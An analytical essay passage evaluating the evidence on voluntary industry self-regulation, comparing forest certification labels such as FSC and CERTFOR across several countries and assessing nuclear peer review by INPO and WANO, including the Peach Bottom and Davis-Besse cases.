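Researchers who studied pollution under Responsible Care had to rely on emissions data that chemical companies reported themselves. In forestry, satellites record members' and non-members' land in the same way, and field teams can count the trees and animals that remain. Forestry also has rival labels with different backers, so researchers can test whether it matters who writes a club's rules.

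### Two families of labels

Environmental groups helped found the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993, a year after governments at the Rio Earth Summit failed to agree on a treaty against tropical deforestation. The FSC's members vote in three chambers (environmental, social and economic), each with a third of the votes, so timber companies can't change the rules without support from outside the industry. Its ten principles cover subjects such as workers' rights, indigenous people's land and the protection of valuable forests. More than two dozen countries have adapted them into national standards.

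Industry and landowners responded with their own labels. The main US trade association for forest companies launched the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) in the mid-1990s. In 1999 European forest owners founded what is now the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), which sets general requirements and endorses national schemes that meet them. The schemes it has endorsed include SFI and Chile's CERTFOR.

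The two families differ much less in how they check compliance. Under both, an outside certifier inspects the forest and an accreditation body supervises the certifier. FSC certificates last five years, with annual inspections. The landowner usually chooses and pays the certifier, as factories did under Gujarat's old system.

In Sweden, the two labels have seven certifiers in total. Owners have up to three months to correct a serious breach of the rules, or a year for a small one, before they lose the certificate. One large Swedish buyer paid about 2% more for wood with either label and about 4% more for wood with both. At those prices, an owner who wanted only one label had no financial reason to choose the stricter one.

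Competition has changed both industry-run and NGO-backed labels. Early outside assessments of CERTFOR found that it protected natural forests weakly, but its final standard for plantations clearly limited the conversion of natural forests. Heilmayr and Lambin (2016), in *Impacts of nonstate, market-driven governance on Chilean forests*, think the existence of FSC may have made the standard stricter. SFI originally relied on members' own reports, but later added outside audits and separated from the trade association. FSC has made certification easier for producers by letting manufacturers mix certified wood with some kinds of uncertified wood and letting small owners share a group certificate. Competition probably contributed to these changes, though FSC also had its own reasons to want more labelled wood on the market. In Sweden, the industry-run and NGO-backed labels now have very similar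 requirements.

### Three schemes with the same promise in Chile

The most direct comparison of the two families comes from Chile, where timber companies were replacing natural forest with pine and eucalyptus plantations. Between 1986 and 2011 the owners of the properties that Heilmayr and Lambin studied converted 38% of their natural forest in this way. Three schemes tried to stop it:

- The forestry trade association and several quasi-governmental agencies developed CERTFOR without environmental groups. The two largest companies, Arauco and CMPC, chose it for most of their subsidiaries.
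- Other companies chose FSC, and nearly all of the early ones helped to write its Chilean standard alongside other interest groups.
- In 2003 Arauco and CMPC signed a moratorium on clearing natural forest, after an environmental group had urged American consumers to boycott Chilean timber without an FSC label. The retailer Home Depot helped to arrange the talks, and ten environmental groups signed too.

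All three schemes banned further conversion and required outside monitoring. Heilmayr and Lambin used satellite-based maps to calculate how fast each property lost natural forest to plantations in 1986–2001 and 2001–2011. They then applied difference-in-differences to properties matched on features such as location, land quality and potential profit from plantations.

| Scheme on the property | Change in the share of natural forest converted each year (percentage points) | 95% interval |
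|---|---|---|
| FSC only | −0.87 | −1.24 to −0.50 |
| Moratorium only | −0.51 | −0.81 to −0.20 |
| CERTFOR only | No significant reduction | |
| Any of the three | −0.34 | −0.63 to −0.04 |

The last row is a reduction of 2% to 23%. It is no longer statistically significant when the analysis allows for similarities between properties of the same company (p = 0.17), but the results for FSC and the moratorium remain significant. FSC's advantage over CERTFOR held in all three versions of the analysis.

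Even so, none of the schemes kept its promise to end conversion. Together they saved about 3,800 hectares, while owners converted 124,000 over the 25 years. The second period starts before the schemes did, so these figures understate the schemes' effect once they were running.

Stanford University's *Stanford researchers find effective recipe for slowing deforestation* credited cooperation between companies and environmentalists with slowing deforestation. Heilmayr and Lambin do not claim that cooperation caused the better results, because they had only three schemes to compare. Companies also chose their own schemes, and those that chose FSC had already been clearing less forest. The method removes that fixed difference, but it cannot rule out that some companies chose FSC because they already planned to stop clearing and sell to green buyers.

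Another possible explanation is FSC's rules, which restricted the certification of plantations that had replaced natural forest after 1994, so companies that had cleared forest since then could find some of their plantations ineligible. CERTFOR had no such penalty. FSC may well have had this rule because of environmental groups' influence, but an industry club could adopt the same rule without them. In most versions of the analysis, properties under both FSC and the moratorium did worse than those under FSC alone, which we wouldn't expect if pressure from environmental groups were enough. This may be because campaigners had targeted the companies that cleared most.

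*The impacts of forest certification for Chilean forestry businesses* reports a similar ranking. Both CERTFOR and FSC encouraged companies to obey the law, while FSC also encouraged improvements beyond what it required and deepened changes that CERTFOR had begun. Arauco and CMPC eventually sought FSC certification after environmental groups kept criticising CERTFOR.

### No measurable benefit from either label in Sweden

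Sweden also has both labels, but certification there seems to have made little difference. Nordén, Coria and Villalobos studied small private owners in *Evaluation of the Impact of Forest Certification on Environmental Outcomes in Sweden*. They could not study the large companies because all of them had FSC certificates, leaving no uncertified ones for comparison.

The Swedish Forest Agency randomly samples plots that owners plan to fell. Its inspectors visit unannounced and return about a year after felling to record how much of the sensitive habitat, buffer strips and unusual trees has survived. The researchers phoned the owners to find out which plots had been certified at the time, then compared them with uncertified plots that had similar soil, location and owners.

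Certification did not improve the protection of these areas. It also had no clear effect on the number of trees and tall stumps that owners left for wildlife, or on how much forest they set aside. In the raw data, owners had damaged at least part of the protected area on 62% of certified plots and 66% of uncertified ones. The figure was 75% for plots with only an FSC certificate and 56% for those with only a PEFC one. This is the opposite of the Chilean ranking, but the groups were small (53 and 75 plots) and their owners may have differed in other ways.

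The main weakness of the Swedish evidence is that it does not show how owners behaved before they joined. If careless owners were more likely to seek certification, the data could hide a real benefit. That seems unlikely, since joining is easier for owners who already meet the rules, but the data can't exclude it. Fewer than half of the owners took part in the phone survey, although the participants' plots resembled those in the full sample in size and damage.

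### FSC and deforestation in Mexico and Indonesia

Most other studies test FSC alone. In *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?*, Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2015) used satellite images to follow 3,010 Mexican forests from 2001 to 2012. All had logging permits, and 64 had FSC certificates at some point. They compared each forest in years with and without a certificate, allowing for changes that affected every forest in a given year. They did this for the full sample, for certified forests matched with similar uncertified ones in the same region, and for the 64 certified forests alone.

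Certification had no significant effect in any version of the analysis. The main estimates imply that it increased clearing by 18% to 33%, but they are very imprecise. With the matched forests, the 95% interval runs from roughly a quarter less clearing to four-fifths more. FSC is therefore unlikely to have halved deforestation, but a smaller reduction remains possible. The researchers also found no effects in particular regions, in forests with selective logging or in individual years. Blackman and colleagues (2018) reached the same conclusion in the published version of the study.

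The estimates for individual years rise in the fourth year of a certificate and drop sharply in the fifth, just before recertification. Blackman and colleagues suggest that managers may clear forest early so that the next audit goes smoothly. The pattern isn't statistically significant, so it is weak evidence, but any club with a predictable inspection schedule could have this problem.

The result from Indonesia is more favourable. Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015), in *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia*, compared 67 villages in four FSC-certified logging concessions on Borneo with similar villages in uncertified ones. They estimate that certification raised forest cover by 5 percentage points (95% interval: about −1 to 11). They also found less air pollution and fewer respiratory infections in certified villages, but no clear effect on forest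 fires.

The four concessions belonged to different companies, and villages in the same concession had the same logging company. The study therefore has something closer to four independent cases than 67. The measure of forest cover is also unusual. For each village, Miteva and colleagues subtracted the change before certification from the change after it:

$$(y_{2008}-y_{2006})-(y_{2006}-y_{2000})$$

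Here $y$ is the percentage of the village covered by forest. The first period lasts two years and the second lasts six, so a steady trend doesn't cancel out. Suppose a certified village loses 2 points of forest every year, before and after certification, and an uncertified one loses 1 point every year. The certified village scores −4 − (−12) = 8 and the other scores −2 − (−6) = 4, so certification appears to save 4 points of forest although it changed nothing. Miteva and colleagues mention that both groups lost forest before 2006 and that certified concessions recovered faster afterwards, which counts against this explanation, but the 5-point estimate is still weak evidence.

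### Counting animals in the Congo Basin

In central Africa, much of the harm from logging comes from hunting. Logging roads let hunters into remote forest, and workers' families need meat. FSC-certified companies close old roads, ban the transport of wild meat, provide other food and employ rangers. Satellites that measure tree cover would miss nearly all of this.

In *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC*, Zwerts, Sterck and colleagues (2024) counted animals in seven certified concessions in Gabon and the Republic of Congo and in the nearest similar uncertified ones. They placed 474 automatic cameras on regular grids for two to three months, usually in both concessions in a pair at once. The cameras took nearly 1.3 million photos and recorded 55 mammal species.

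| Body weight | Encounters in certified concessions relative to uncertified ones |
|---|---|
| Over 100 kg | 2.7 times as many |
| 30–100 kg | 2.5 times as many |
| 10–30 kg | 3.5 times as many |
| Under 10 kg | No clear difference |

The field teams also found fewer cartridges, snares and hunting camps in certified concessions. Less hunting should benefit large animals most, because hunters prefer them and they breed more slowly. A general difference in forest quality would probably have affected small mammals too.

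The study has no data from before certification. Companies that already controlled hunting, or whose land had more wildlife, may have been more likely to become certified. Zwerts and colleagues matched the sites on distance from roads, rivers, villages and protected areas, but could not match them on managers' past conduct. The 14 concessions belonged to only 11 companies, and one certified company refused to take part.

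Some animals may also have moved to safer concessions. Forest elephants range across several concessions and avoid dangerous places. If two concessions had 30 elephants each and 10 moved to the safer one, it would have twice as many as the other without any increase in the total. Movement is a less convincing explanation for the smaller species, which had the largest difference. WCS's *New Study Confirms FSC Certified Forests Help Wildlife Thrive in the Congo Basin* notes that two conservation groups, WWF and WCS itself, supported the research. A repeat by others would therefore be useful, although the photos and data are much harder to distort than a company's own report.

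### Does it matter who runs the label?

Only the Chilean and Swedish studies test an industry- or owner-led label while correcting for who joined. FSC did better than its rival in Chile, and neither label had a clear effect in Sweden. Both results could be explained by the content of the rules mattering more than who runs the label. In Chile, FSC had a penalty that its rival lacked, while the two Swedish standards had become much alike. But two countries are too few to confirm this explanation.

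The evidence on SFI is weaker. Blackman and colleagues cite a Texas study in which loggers followed recommended practices more often when they delivered to SFI-certified mills, and another in which owners certified by SFI or FSC had stronger practices for protecting wildlife. Neither study corrected for the likelihood that the owners who joined were already more careful. Certified forest managers surveyed in the United States and Canada reported substantial changes under both labels, but they had an obvious interest in reporting them.

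FSC's better reputation among researchers is therefore partly due to the attention it has had. Resources for the Future's *Eco-certification in developing countries* describes an early review of labels for bananas, coffee, fish, timber and tourism. The review found only 46 relevant studies, of which just 11 used credible methods. The timber studies focused on FSC. Romero, Sills and colleagues argued in *Evaluation of the impacts of Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) certification* that, after more than 20 years, even FSC still needed a rigorous evaluation in the tropics.

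The backing of environmental groups is not enough by itself. Blackman and colleagues found six earlier studies of forest certification that tried to correct for who joined. Only the Indonesian one found that FSC reduced deforestation. Studies in Peru and Cameroon found no such effect, and one in the Brazilian Amazon found only minor environmental benefits. In Honduras, certified loggers used gentler methods, but fewer young trees grew back on their plots. But Zwerts and colleagues cite later work in the Congo Basin that linked FSC to less deforestation.

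### Why so many studies find no effect

Many certified forests were well managed before they joined. Early campaigns for FSC in Mexico targeted the best-run forests, not those with serious illegal logging or deforestation. The corrections that certifiers demanded fit this explanation. Blackman and two colleagues examined more than 1,000 such demands at 35 Mexican forests and found that most concerned minor procedures. Social, economic and legal matters came up more often than environmental ones. A study of FSC in Bolivia also found that most demands were for easy corrections.

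Other evidence is more encouraging. A review of 129 certified forests in 21 countries found that most of the certifiers' demands required changes on the ground. The Rainforest Alliance had a stake in the result, because it both ran the certification programme and published the review. Another study, of 123 tropical forests in Latin America and the Caribbean, found that certifiers raised a given problem less often at recertification than at the first assessment. This could be because managers had improved or because auditors were checking less thoroughly.

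Weak enforcement is the more likely explanation in Sweden, where there was plenty of room to improve. Certification rules there require owners to leave at least ten trees and three tall stumps per hectare after felling. Among plots whose owners were certified at some point, 66% had too few trees and 79% too few stumps. Some of these owners joined only after felling, so not every shortfall was a breach. But shortfalls were so common that yearly spot checks of a few members in each group evidently did not make most owners comply. Certifiers depend on landowners for business, which may be part of the reason, but no study of forest labels has isolated the effect of who pays the certifier.

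Deforestation is also a poor measure of what certification is supposed to change. Mexican owners in the study cleared only about 0.1% of their forest a year, or 3.6 hectares in a forest of average size, so even a good label could not have prevented much clearing. FSC permits logging and mostly regulates how companies do it, such as which trees they cut, where they build roads and how they treat workers. In Indonesia, certification increased the area of forest with gaps by about 4 square kilometres per village on average. Miteva and colleagues think selective logging caused the gaps. The satellite images could not show whether certification had reduced the damage loggers did to the soil and the remaining trees.

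In Chile, by contrast, companies were rapidly replacing natural forest with plantations, which all three schemes banned. This change is visible in satellite images, so environmental groups and buyers could check compliance without relying on an auditor. A rule about stumps or snares would have been much harder for them to check.

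## The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations: case studies and plant records

US nuclear companies inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to check on conduct such as whether reactor operators are awake. Satellites can't show this, though they can show whether a company has cleared a forest. The companies founded INPO because of the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, which partly melted a reactor core and cost billions of dollars.

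INPO's founders told the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that the industry had "equated safety with compliance with regulation". The president's commission on the accident also considered compliance insufficient and called on companies to write and enforce stricter standards of their own. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, the companies incorporated INPO before the commission published its final report. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) reports that every utility running or building a nuclear plant had joined by the end of 1980, and that by 1985 INPO had more than 400 employees and an annual budget of $44 million.

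### How INPO inspects a plant

Much of what outsiders know about INPO's methods comes from *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor. INPO writes performance objectives that are broader and more demanding than the NRC's rules, and lets each company decide how to meet them. At the time of the report, INPO evaluated each plant about every 17 months.

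INPO's field notes from a 1985 visit to the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania show how an evaluation worked. INPO staff and visiting employees of other companies each took an area, such as operations or maintenance, and watched people work. They compared what they saw with numbered objectives, one of which was that managers should monitor the plant's activities and use what they learned to improve them. For each shortcoming, they wrote a finding and a recommendation.

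The team then presented its findings to the company's chief executive at an exit meeting. Afterwards, INPO's president met the chief executive privately to discuss the overall rating, on a scale where 5 was the worst. After a poor rating, INPO made follow-up visits and could schedule the next evaluation early.

Ratings can affect a company's insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer set up by the utilities, covers damage to plants and the cost of replacing their power during long outages. In 1984 it made access to INPO's evaluations a condition of insuring the owner of Peach Bottom. Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists insurance rates among the pressures that make INPO effective. The blogger Devanney, an enthusiast for INPO, thinks it would be almost impossible to insure a US plant that did not belong to it. If so, a company cannot realistically escape a bad rating by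 resigning, although resigning was a realistic option for members of Responsible Care.

INPO also accredits the programmes that train reactor staff. David and colleagues report that the number of training staff grew eightfold between 1979 and 1989, and that the number of full-scale control-room simulators rose from 12 to 71 by 1988. The number of reactors grew by only 66% in the decade after the accident. The NRC was also demanding more training in those years, so this growth cannot all be attributed to INPO.

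Between visits, INPO studies equipment failures and mistakes at members' plants and warns other members whose plants could have the same problems. In February 1990, for example, it alerted them to faulty settings on a type of pressure-relief valve. It now collects data on everything from individual components to a plant's monthly power output, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

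### Secrecy and the regulator

INPO keeps its evaluations and warnings from the public. Its officials told GAO that publicity would make companies less candid and more defensive. They also feared that companies worried about their public image would do only what the law requires. The argument is reasonable for an inspection that depends on operators admitting mistakes. But secrecy prevents customers and neighbours from rewarding well-run plants, as buyers can with a forest label. INPO instead informs people who can put direct pressure on a plant's managers, including chief executives, directors and the insurer.

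The NRC's inspectors at each plant must read the evaluations and check that the company has reported any serious problem, but they may not keep copies or base regulatory action on them. The NRC introduced the reading requirement in 1990, after members of Congress complained that the agency had licensed the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire without reviewing some of INPO's reports on the plant.

GAO found no evidence that the NRC was then using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, but INPO's work had sometimes led the NRC to do less. In 1982 the NRC reduced one type of management inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work. These inspections were separate from the roughly 6,000 a year in which the NRC checked safety and compliance with its rules. In about 12 cases over two years, the NRC also decided not to issue a public safety notice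 because INPO had already warned the industry privately. GAO recommended that the NRC publish such notices even when INPO had issued a warning.

### Peach Bottom

Joseph Rees's book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the best-known case study of INPO. Rees describes meetings at which INPO's president showed chief executives one another's ratings, so an executive whose plant was rated poorly had to face colleagues whose companies it endangered. Rees calls this "communitarian regulation" and argues that it worked partly because the NRC could close a plant if peer pressure failed.

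Peach Bottom shows both parts of that argument. In December 1984 INPO found that the plant's performance was declining, and told the chief executive and chief operating officer of the Philadelphia Electric Company, which ran the plant, that managers were unwilling to confront staff who fell short. A year later it gave the plant its lowest rating. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the chief executive, James Everett, that standards were "unacceptably low". The campaign group Three Mile Island Alert counts 431 shortfalls in that evaluation, 141 of them involving staff conduct. Managers reacted so defensively that Pate sent a special letter. He also met Everett privately in April 1986. That October the plant's rating improved slightly, to 4.

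On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had complained about the operators' conduct for years but had not discovered that they were sleeping. The NRC learned of it from General Electric engineers whom the utility had hired to make the control room more professional. The engineers had first tried to get managers to act. In the utility's own investigation, witnesses said that operators played video games and had rubber-band fights, and that on one occasion everyone in the control room was asleep.

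After the shutdown, INPO took its concerns to the company's board. In August 1987 Pate warned a committee of the board that the company's recovery plan might satisfy the NRC but was unlikely to bring lasting change. In September INPO gave the plant its lowest rating again. In December it asked to see the evidence from the company's investigation, and the company at first refused. In January 1988 Pate wrote to the committee that the company had disciplined people at the plant but apparently nobody at headquarters. He asked the company to show the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the head of the NRC.

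Austin, a senior executive at the company, forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin 1988). Austin wrote that the letter raised no new substantive issues, but that the company was looking for an outsider to lead its nuclear business. By August 1988 the company had a new chief executive, Joseph Paquette (Commonwealth of Pennsylvania 1988). The NRC had also decided to fine both the company and some of its employees (NRC 1988).

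INPO deserves credit for identifying weak management more than two years before the shutdown and for insisting afterwards that the problem lay at headquarters. Few trade associations would send such a letter about a member to its insurer and regulator. But INPO's private warnings and poor ratings achieved little in those two years, and the company's leadership changed only after the NRC had closed the plant. The NRC had also criticised the company's management in 1986, and it later rejected the company's claim that the trouble was confined to the plant. The case is therefore good evidence that INPO could add to the NRC's pressure, but not that it could have replaced the NRC.

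### Four decades of plant records

The safety and reliability of US reactors improved greatly after 1979:

| Measure | Starting level | Later level |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of an unplanned outage while running, 47 reactors | 100 (1976–79) | 80 (1980–85), 51 (1986–91) |
| Unplanned shutdowns, all reactors | About 530 (1985) | Nearly ten times fewer (2007) |
| Workers' radiation exposure | 100 (1985) | About 17 (2007) |
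| Output as a share of design capacity | 61% (1970s) | 92% (2000s) |

The figures for shutdowns and exposure come from the NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident*. The output figures come from Davis and Wolfram's 2011 draft, *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, which covers 103 reactors. The draft also reports 831 automatic emergency shutdowns (scrams) between 1999 and 2009, or 0.73 per reactor per year.

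David and colleagues estimated the outage risk in the first row. Most unplanned outages begin with a scram, which puts great stress on equipment and can turn a small fault into a larger one. Simply counting outages per year would exaggerate the improvement, because reactors spent more time out of service after the accident and an idle reactor cannot have an outage. The researchers therefore used 5,349 periods of continuous operation and estimated the risk that a running reactor would stop unexpectedly on day $t$:

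$$h(t)=\lambda_0(t)\,e^{\alpha_{kj}+x\beta}$$

Here $\lambda_0(t)$ is the usual pattern of risk after a restart, $x$ covers factors such as the time since refuelling, and $\alpha_{kj}$ measures how outage-prone reactor $k$ was in period $j$. If $\alpha_{kj}$ falls by 0.67, the risk roughly halves, because $e^{-0.67}$ is 0.51.

The risk fell significantly at 27 of the 47 reactors and did not rise significantly at any. Most of the improvement was at reactors that had started with a high risk, as these examples show (1 is the average for all reactors in 1976–79):

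| Reactor | 1976–79 | 1986–91 |
|---|---|---|
| Palisades | 2.13 | 0.89 |
| Brunswick 2 | 2.03 | 0.60 |
| Peach Bottom 3 | 1.27 | 0.95 |
| Peach Bottom 2 | 1.11 | 0.96 |
| Point Beach 2 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Three Mile Island 1 | 0.25 | 0.37 |

We would expect this from a club that concentrates on its weakest members. Some of it is probably chance, since reactors that had a run of bad luck in the 1970s would probably have improved anyway. But chance cannot explain why the average risk halved. The change was not significant for either reactor at Peach Bottom.

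The last row shows a reason for caution about the measure. Three Mile Island 1, the undamaged reactor next to the one that melted, had the lowest estimated risk of all 47 before the accident. A reactor can run for months without an unplanned outage and still have operators who are unprepared for an emergency. Companies also have a financial reason to prevent outages, whether or not they care about safety. INPO's Jeff Place puts the cost of recovering from even a very simple scram at about $10 million.

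### Rival explanations

Other explanations for the improvement are hard to rule out because there are no non-members for comparison. The most serious is government regulation, which became stricter at the same time. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, treat Three Mile Island as a natural experiment that suddenly and permanently intensified NRC regulation. David and colleagues describe the NRC as leading the effort to improve safety. In the late 1980s, the agency also kept several plants closed for years because it considered them unsafe.

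Two studies link specific NRC requirements to safety, without showing how much they contributed to the overall improvement:

- From 1988 the NRC required plants to analyse their vulnerability to accidents, and most did this by estimating the probability of each way an accident could happen. UCLA Anderson Review's *What Delivers a 20-to-1 ROI in the Energy Business?* describes a study by Blanco, Caro and Corbett of more than 25,000 incident records from 1985 to 1998. Safety-related events fell by 12% after plants adopted the method, mostly because fewer problems recurred.
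- *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that reactors that waited longer for an operating licence later had fewer reportable safety events.

Preventing recurring problems is also one of INPO's main jobs, so its work could account for part of the 12%. The NRC's and INPO's contributions may not be separable. If INPO is better at finding weaknesses and the NRC is better at forcing companies to fix them, removing either could undo most of the benefit.

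Deregulated electricity markets are a weaker explanation, mainly because they came too late. Between 1999 and 2007, utilities sold 48 of the 103 reactors to companies that competed on wholesale markets and lost revenue whenever a reactor stopped. The outage risk had halved long before these sales. Davis and Wolfram (2012) find that deregulation and the resulting mergers were associated with a 10% increase in operating performance, mostly because outages became shorter. A draft of the study shows that scrams also fell, but not significantly (p = 0.09).

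*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) used difference-in-differences and found that safety improved at the reactors that were sold. Hausman's summary of the research reports fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and less radiation exposure, though the individual estimates are noisy. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) corrected problems in the data and methods of this line of research. It found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, and no significant effect when it left out 2008 and 2009.

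The sales also provide some evidence of INPO's limits. All these reactors stayed under its supervision, so it cannot have caused the difference between sold and unsold reactors. Many of the sold reactors had performed poorly for years, and a financial incentive seems to have raised their output when nearly two decades of INPO evaluations had not. But higher output does not necessarily mean better safety. Davis and Wolfram also note that several of these reactors had unusually long shutdowns just before the sales, though excluding them gave similar results.

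Much of the rise in output probably came from experience, as engineers gradually removed technical faults and learned how to maintain the equipment. Davis and Wolfram note that output also rose at nuclear plants worldwide in the 1980s and 1990s. INPO may have helped US plants learn faster by spreading lessons between them, but the worldwide rise suggests that much of the improvement would have happened anyway.

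Plant closures explain little of the rise in average performance. Davis and Wolfram's figures cover only reactors still operating in 2000, so the closure of poor performers before then could not have raised the average. David and colleagues followed the same 47 reactors throughout, although one, Browns Ferry 1, did not run in the last period.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, found that acid had eaten a cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the reactor. The NRC explains that this water can seep through cracks in metal parts and evaporate, leaving acid deposits that corrode the steel.

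There had been plenty of warning. According to Nuclear Engineering International, staff had to clean boric acid and rust off the plant's air coolers nine times in 1999, after several years in which the coolers had needed no cleaning. FirstEnergy, the owner, later said that it had recognised each problem but not what they meant together. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* summarises the findings of an NRC task force, which concluded that the damage was preventable. The task force blamed the NRC, the owner and the nuclear industry for failing to follow up relevant experience from other plants, which is the kind of information INPO's warning system is meant to spread.

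INPO's evaluations of the plant before the discovery are not public, but an earlier set did reach outsiders, and the campaign group Public Citizen compared them with the NRC's own reports. In 1994 the NRC replied that its overall assessment of Davis-Besse and INPO's were "in substantial agreement". The NRC later missed the danger. In March 1999 it rated the plant's performance acceptable (NRC, 1999). In late 2001 its staff prepared an order to shut the plant by 31 December for an inspection, but they let it run until 16 February after FirstEnergy objected, according to the anti-nuclear group NIRS.

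At a meeting between the NRC and FirstEnergy that August, one participant asked whether outside reviewers, including industry peers, had seen signs of trouble (NRC, 2002). A company executive began his answer by talking about FirstEnergy's own quality auditors. In 1999 they had warned that the company was poor at finding the causes of its problems, and senior managers had done little about it. The auditors had also reported that staff cleaned the reactor's lid thoroughly in 2000.

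The Davis-Besse case counts against INPO whatever rating it had given the plant. A high rating would mean its evaluators missed a serious danger, and a poor one would mean its pressure on the plant failed, as it had at Peach Bottom. Because the ratings are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether INPO needed better inspectors or stronger penalties.

### The case for INPO and the main doubt

The best argument for INPO is that it has many of the features that theory and experiments support. Its inspectors understand reactors, and a poor rating reaches people who can hurt a chief executive's career or a company's finances. Members also have good reason to fear one another's accidents. NRC inspectors who accompanied some of INPO's early evaluations told GAO that the evaluations were effective and more comprehensive than the NRC's own management inspections. At Peach Bottom, INPO confronted a powerful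 member, and the reactors with the highest outage risk improved most in the years after INPO began. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that this record led a White House commission to consider a similar body for offshore drilling, alongside strong federal regulation.

Still, nobody can measure how much of the improvement INPO caused. A 1998 MIT study concluded that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns, but it was a computer simulation, so its result depends on what the modellers assumed about how companies learn. INPO's ratings would allow a better test, because researchers could compare plants just above and just below a threshold that triggers extra visits or pressure, and see whether those below it improved faster. Releasing decades-old ratings would do little harm to candour today, so INPO's reasons for secrecy do not seem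 strong enough to rule this out.

In my judgement, -

though the records cannot prove it- INPO probably made US reactors somewhat safer than the NRC would have made them alone. The size of that benefit is unknown, and the evidence says very little about how INPO would perform without a strong regulator.

### A weaker regulator

That question has become more pressing. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the NRC, at the White House's direction, is cutting back oversight, with fewer inspections planned at power plants, and putting more work into licensing. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, has justified many of the changes by pointing to the industry's own safety culture, and considers INPO's assessments "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh worked at INPO for more than a year on loan from a power company, according to the American Nuclear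 Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*.

INPO is not a substitute for the NRC, even if it is as thorough as Nieh says. INPO cannot order a reactor to shut down, and at Peach Bottom the company's leadership changed only after the NRC ordered a shutdown. Hausman likewise warns that the good safety record of the reactors that were sold may depend on a regulator that can close unsafe plants. Fewer government inspections would also leave fewer chances to catch what INPO misses and give the public less information, because the NRC publishes its findings and INPO does not.

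INPO's coverage is also becoming less complete. Every US utility with a nuclear plant still belongs, but dozens of companies, many of them start-ups, now want to build new kinds of reactor. Nine are in a government pilot programme that aimed to have reactors running by 4 July 2026. As of April, only one of the nine, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join within the year. Insurers may eventually push others to join.

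An adviser to Aalo Atomics, which is also in the pilot, told Camacho that it was too early to commit to INPO's framework because the company didn't yet know how the NRC would oversee small reactors. If other start-ups think the same way, lighter regulation could weaken INPO by giving them less reason to join. Existing members would still share the damage to the industry's reputation if a start-up's reactor had an accident.

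## Nuclear peer review abroad: WANO and Japan

Nuclear companies outside the United States copied INPO's inspections but could not copy its insurer or the NRC. Their record, especially Japan's, gives some idea of how much INPO's methods achieve without that support.

### A worldwide club

Operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow on 15 May 1989. WANO's *Our history* explains that the Chernobyl accident had convinced them, as Three Mile Island had convinced US companies, that an event at one plant affected every plant. Every commercial operator is a member. WANO has regional centres in Atlanta, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo, coordinated by an office in London. According to World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO*, WANO modelled many of its programmes on INPO's. The most important programme is peer review by teams from other companies.

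Before 2011 these reviews put less pressure on managers than INPO's did. WANO introduced an overall plant rating only after the Fukushima accident, so until then chief executives had no scores to compare. INPO also had the insurer's support, and Devanney points out that liability law in effect made US nuclear companies insure one another. WANO's members worked under the laws of more than 30 countries and had no common insurer, and WANO could not count on a strong regulator in each of them.

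Like INPO, WANO keeps its reviews confidential. Its president, Vladimir Asmolov, said in 2012 that it should publish them. A year later its incoming chairman, Jacques Regaldo, rejected the idea in an interview with Dalrymple, citing INPO's argument about candour. Regaldo also declined to share the results of a review of WANO's own offices, for which that argument is harder to accept.

Five months after Fukushima, WANO's managing director, George Felgate, asked an audience in Oxford, "Did WANO fail?" (Felgate 2011, *Post-Fukushima WANO*). He reported that WANO aimed to review each plant every six years, but 21 plants had waited longer, some of them 10 to 13 years. About 30 reactors reported no events to other members, although each was supposed to report at least one a year. Of the most important events in 2010, 62% were directly related to lessons WANO had already collected. Performance had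 stopped improving about five years earlier, and the gap between the best and worst quarters of the industry had not closed, whereas it had begun to close in INPO's early years.

### What reviewers saw at TEPCO's plants

Japan's own peer reviews also began after an accident. In 1999 workers at a fuel plant in Tokaimura accidentally started a nuclear chain reaction, which killed two of them. Thirty-six companies then formed the Nuclear Safety Network to review one another's sites. In 2002 the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant, admitted that it had hidden problems found in inspections. In 2005 the industry set up the Japan Nuclear Technology Institute (JANTI), which absorbed the network, took over its reviews and wrote technical standards.

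In its 2013 reform plan, TEPCO lists the outside reviews of its plants before the Fukushima accident, not counting follow-up visits:

| Site | WANO | JANTI | International Atomic Energy Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima Daiichi | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Fukushima Daini | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Head office | 1 | – | – |

The reviewers' findings mainly concerned operations, maintenance and radiation control. TEPCO made the changes the reviewers asked for, but its employees found the follow-up inspections a burden and seemed to focus on avoiding findings instead of learning from them. Some review or audit was always under way, and according to the plan, the nuclear division probably did not take the results seriously.

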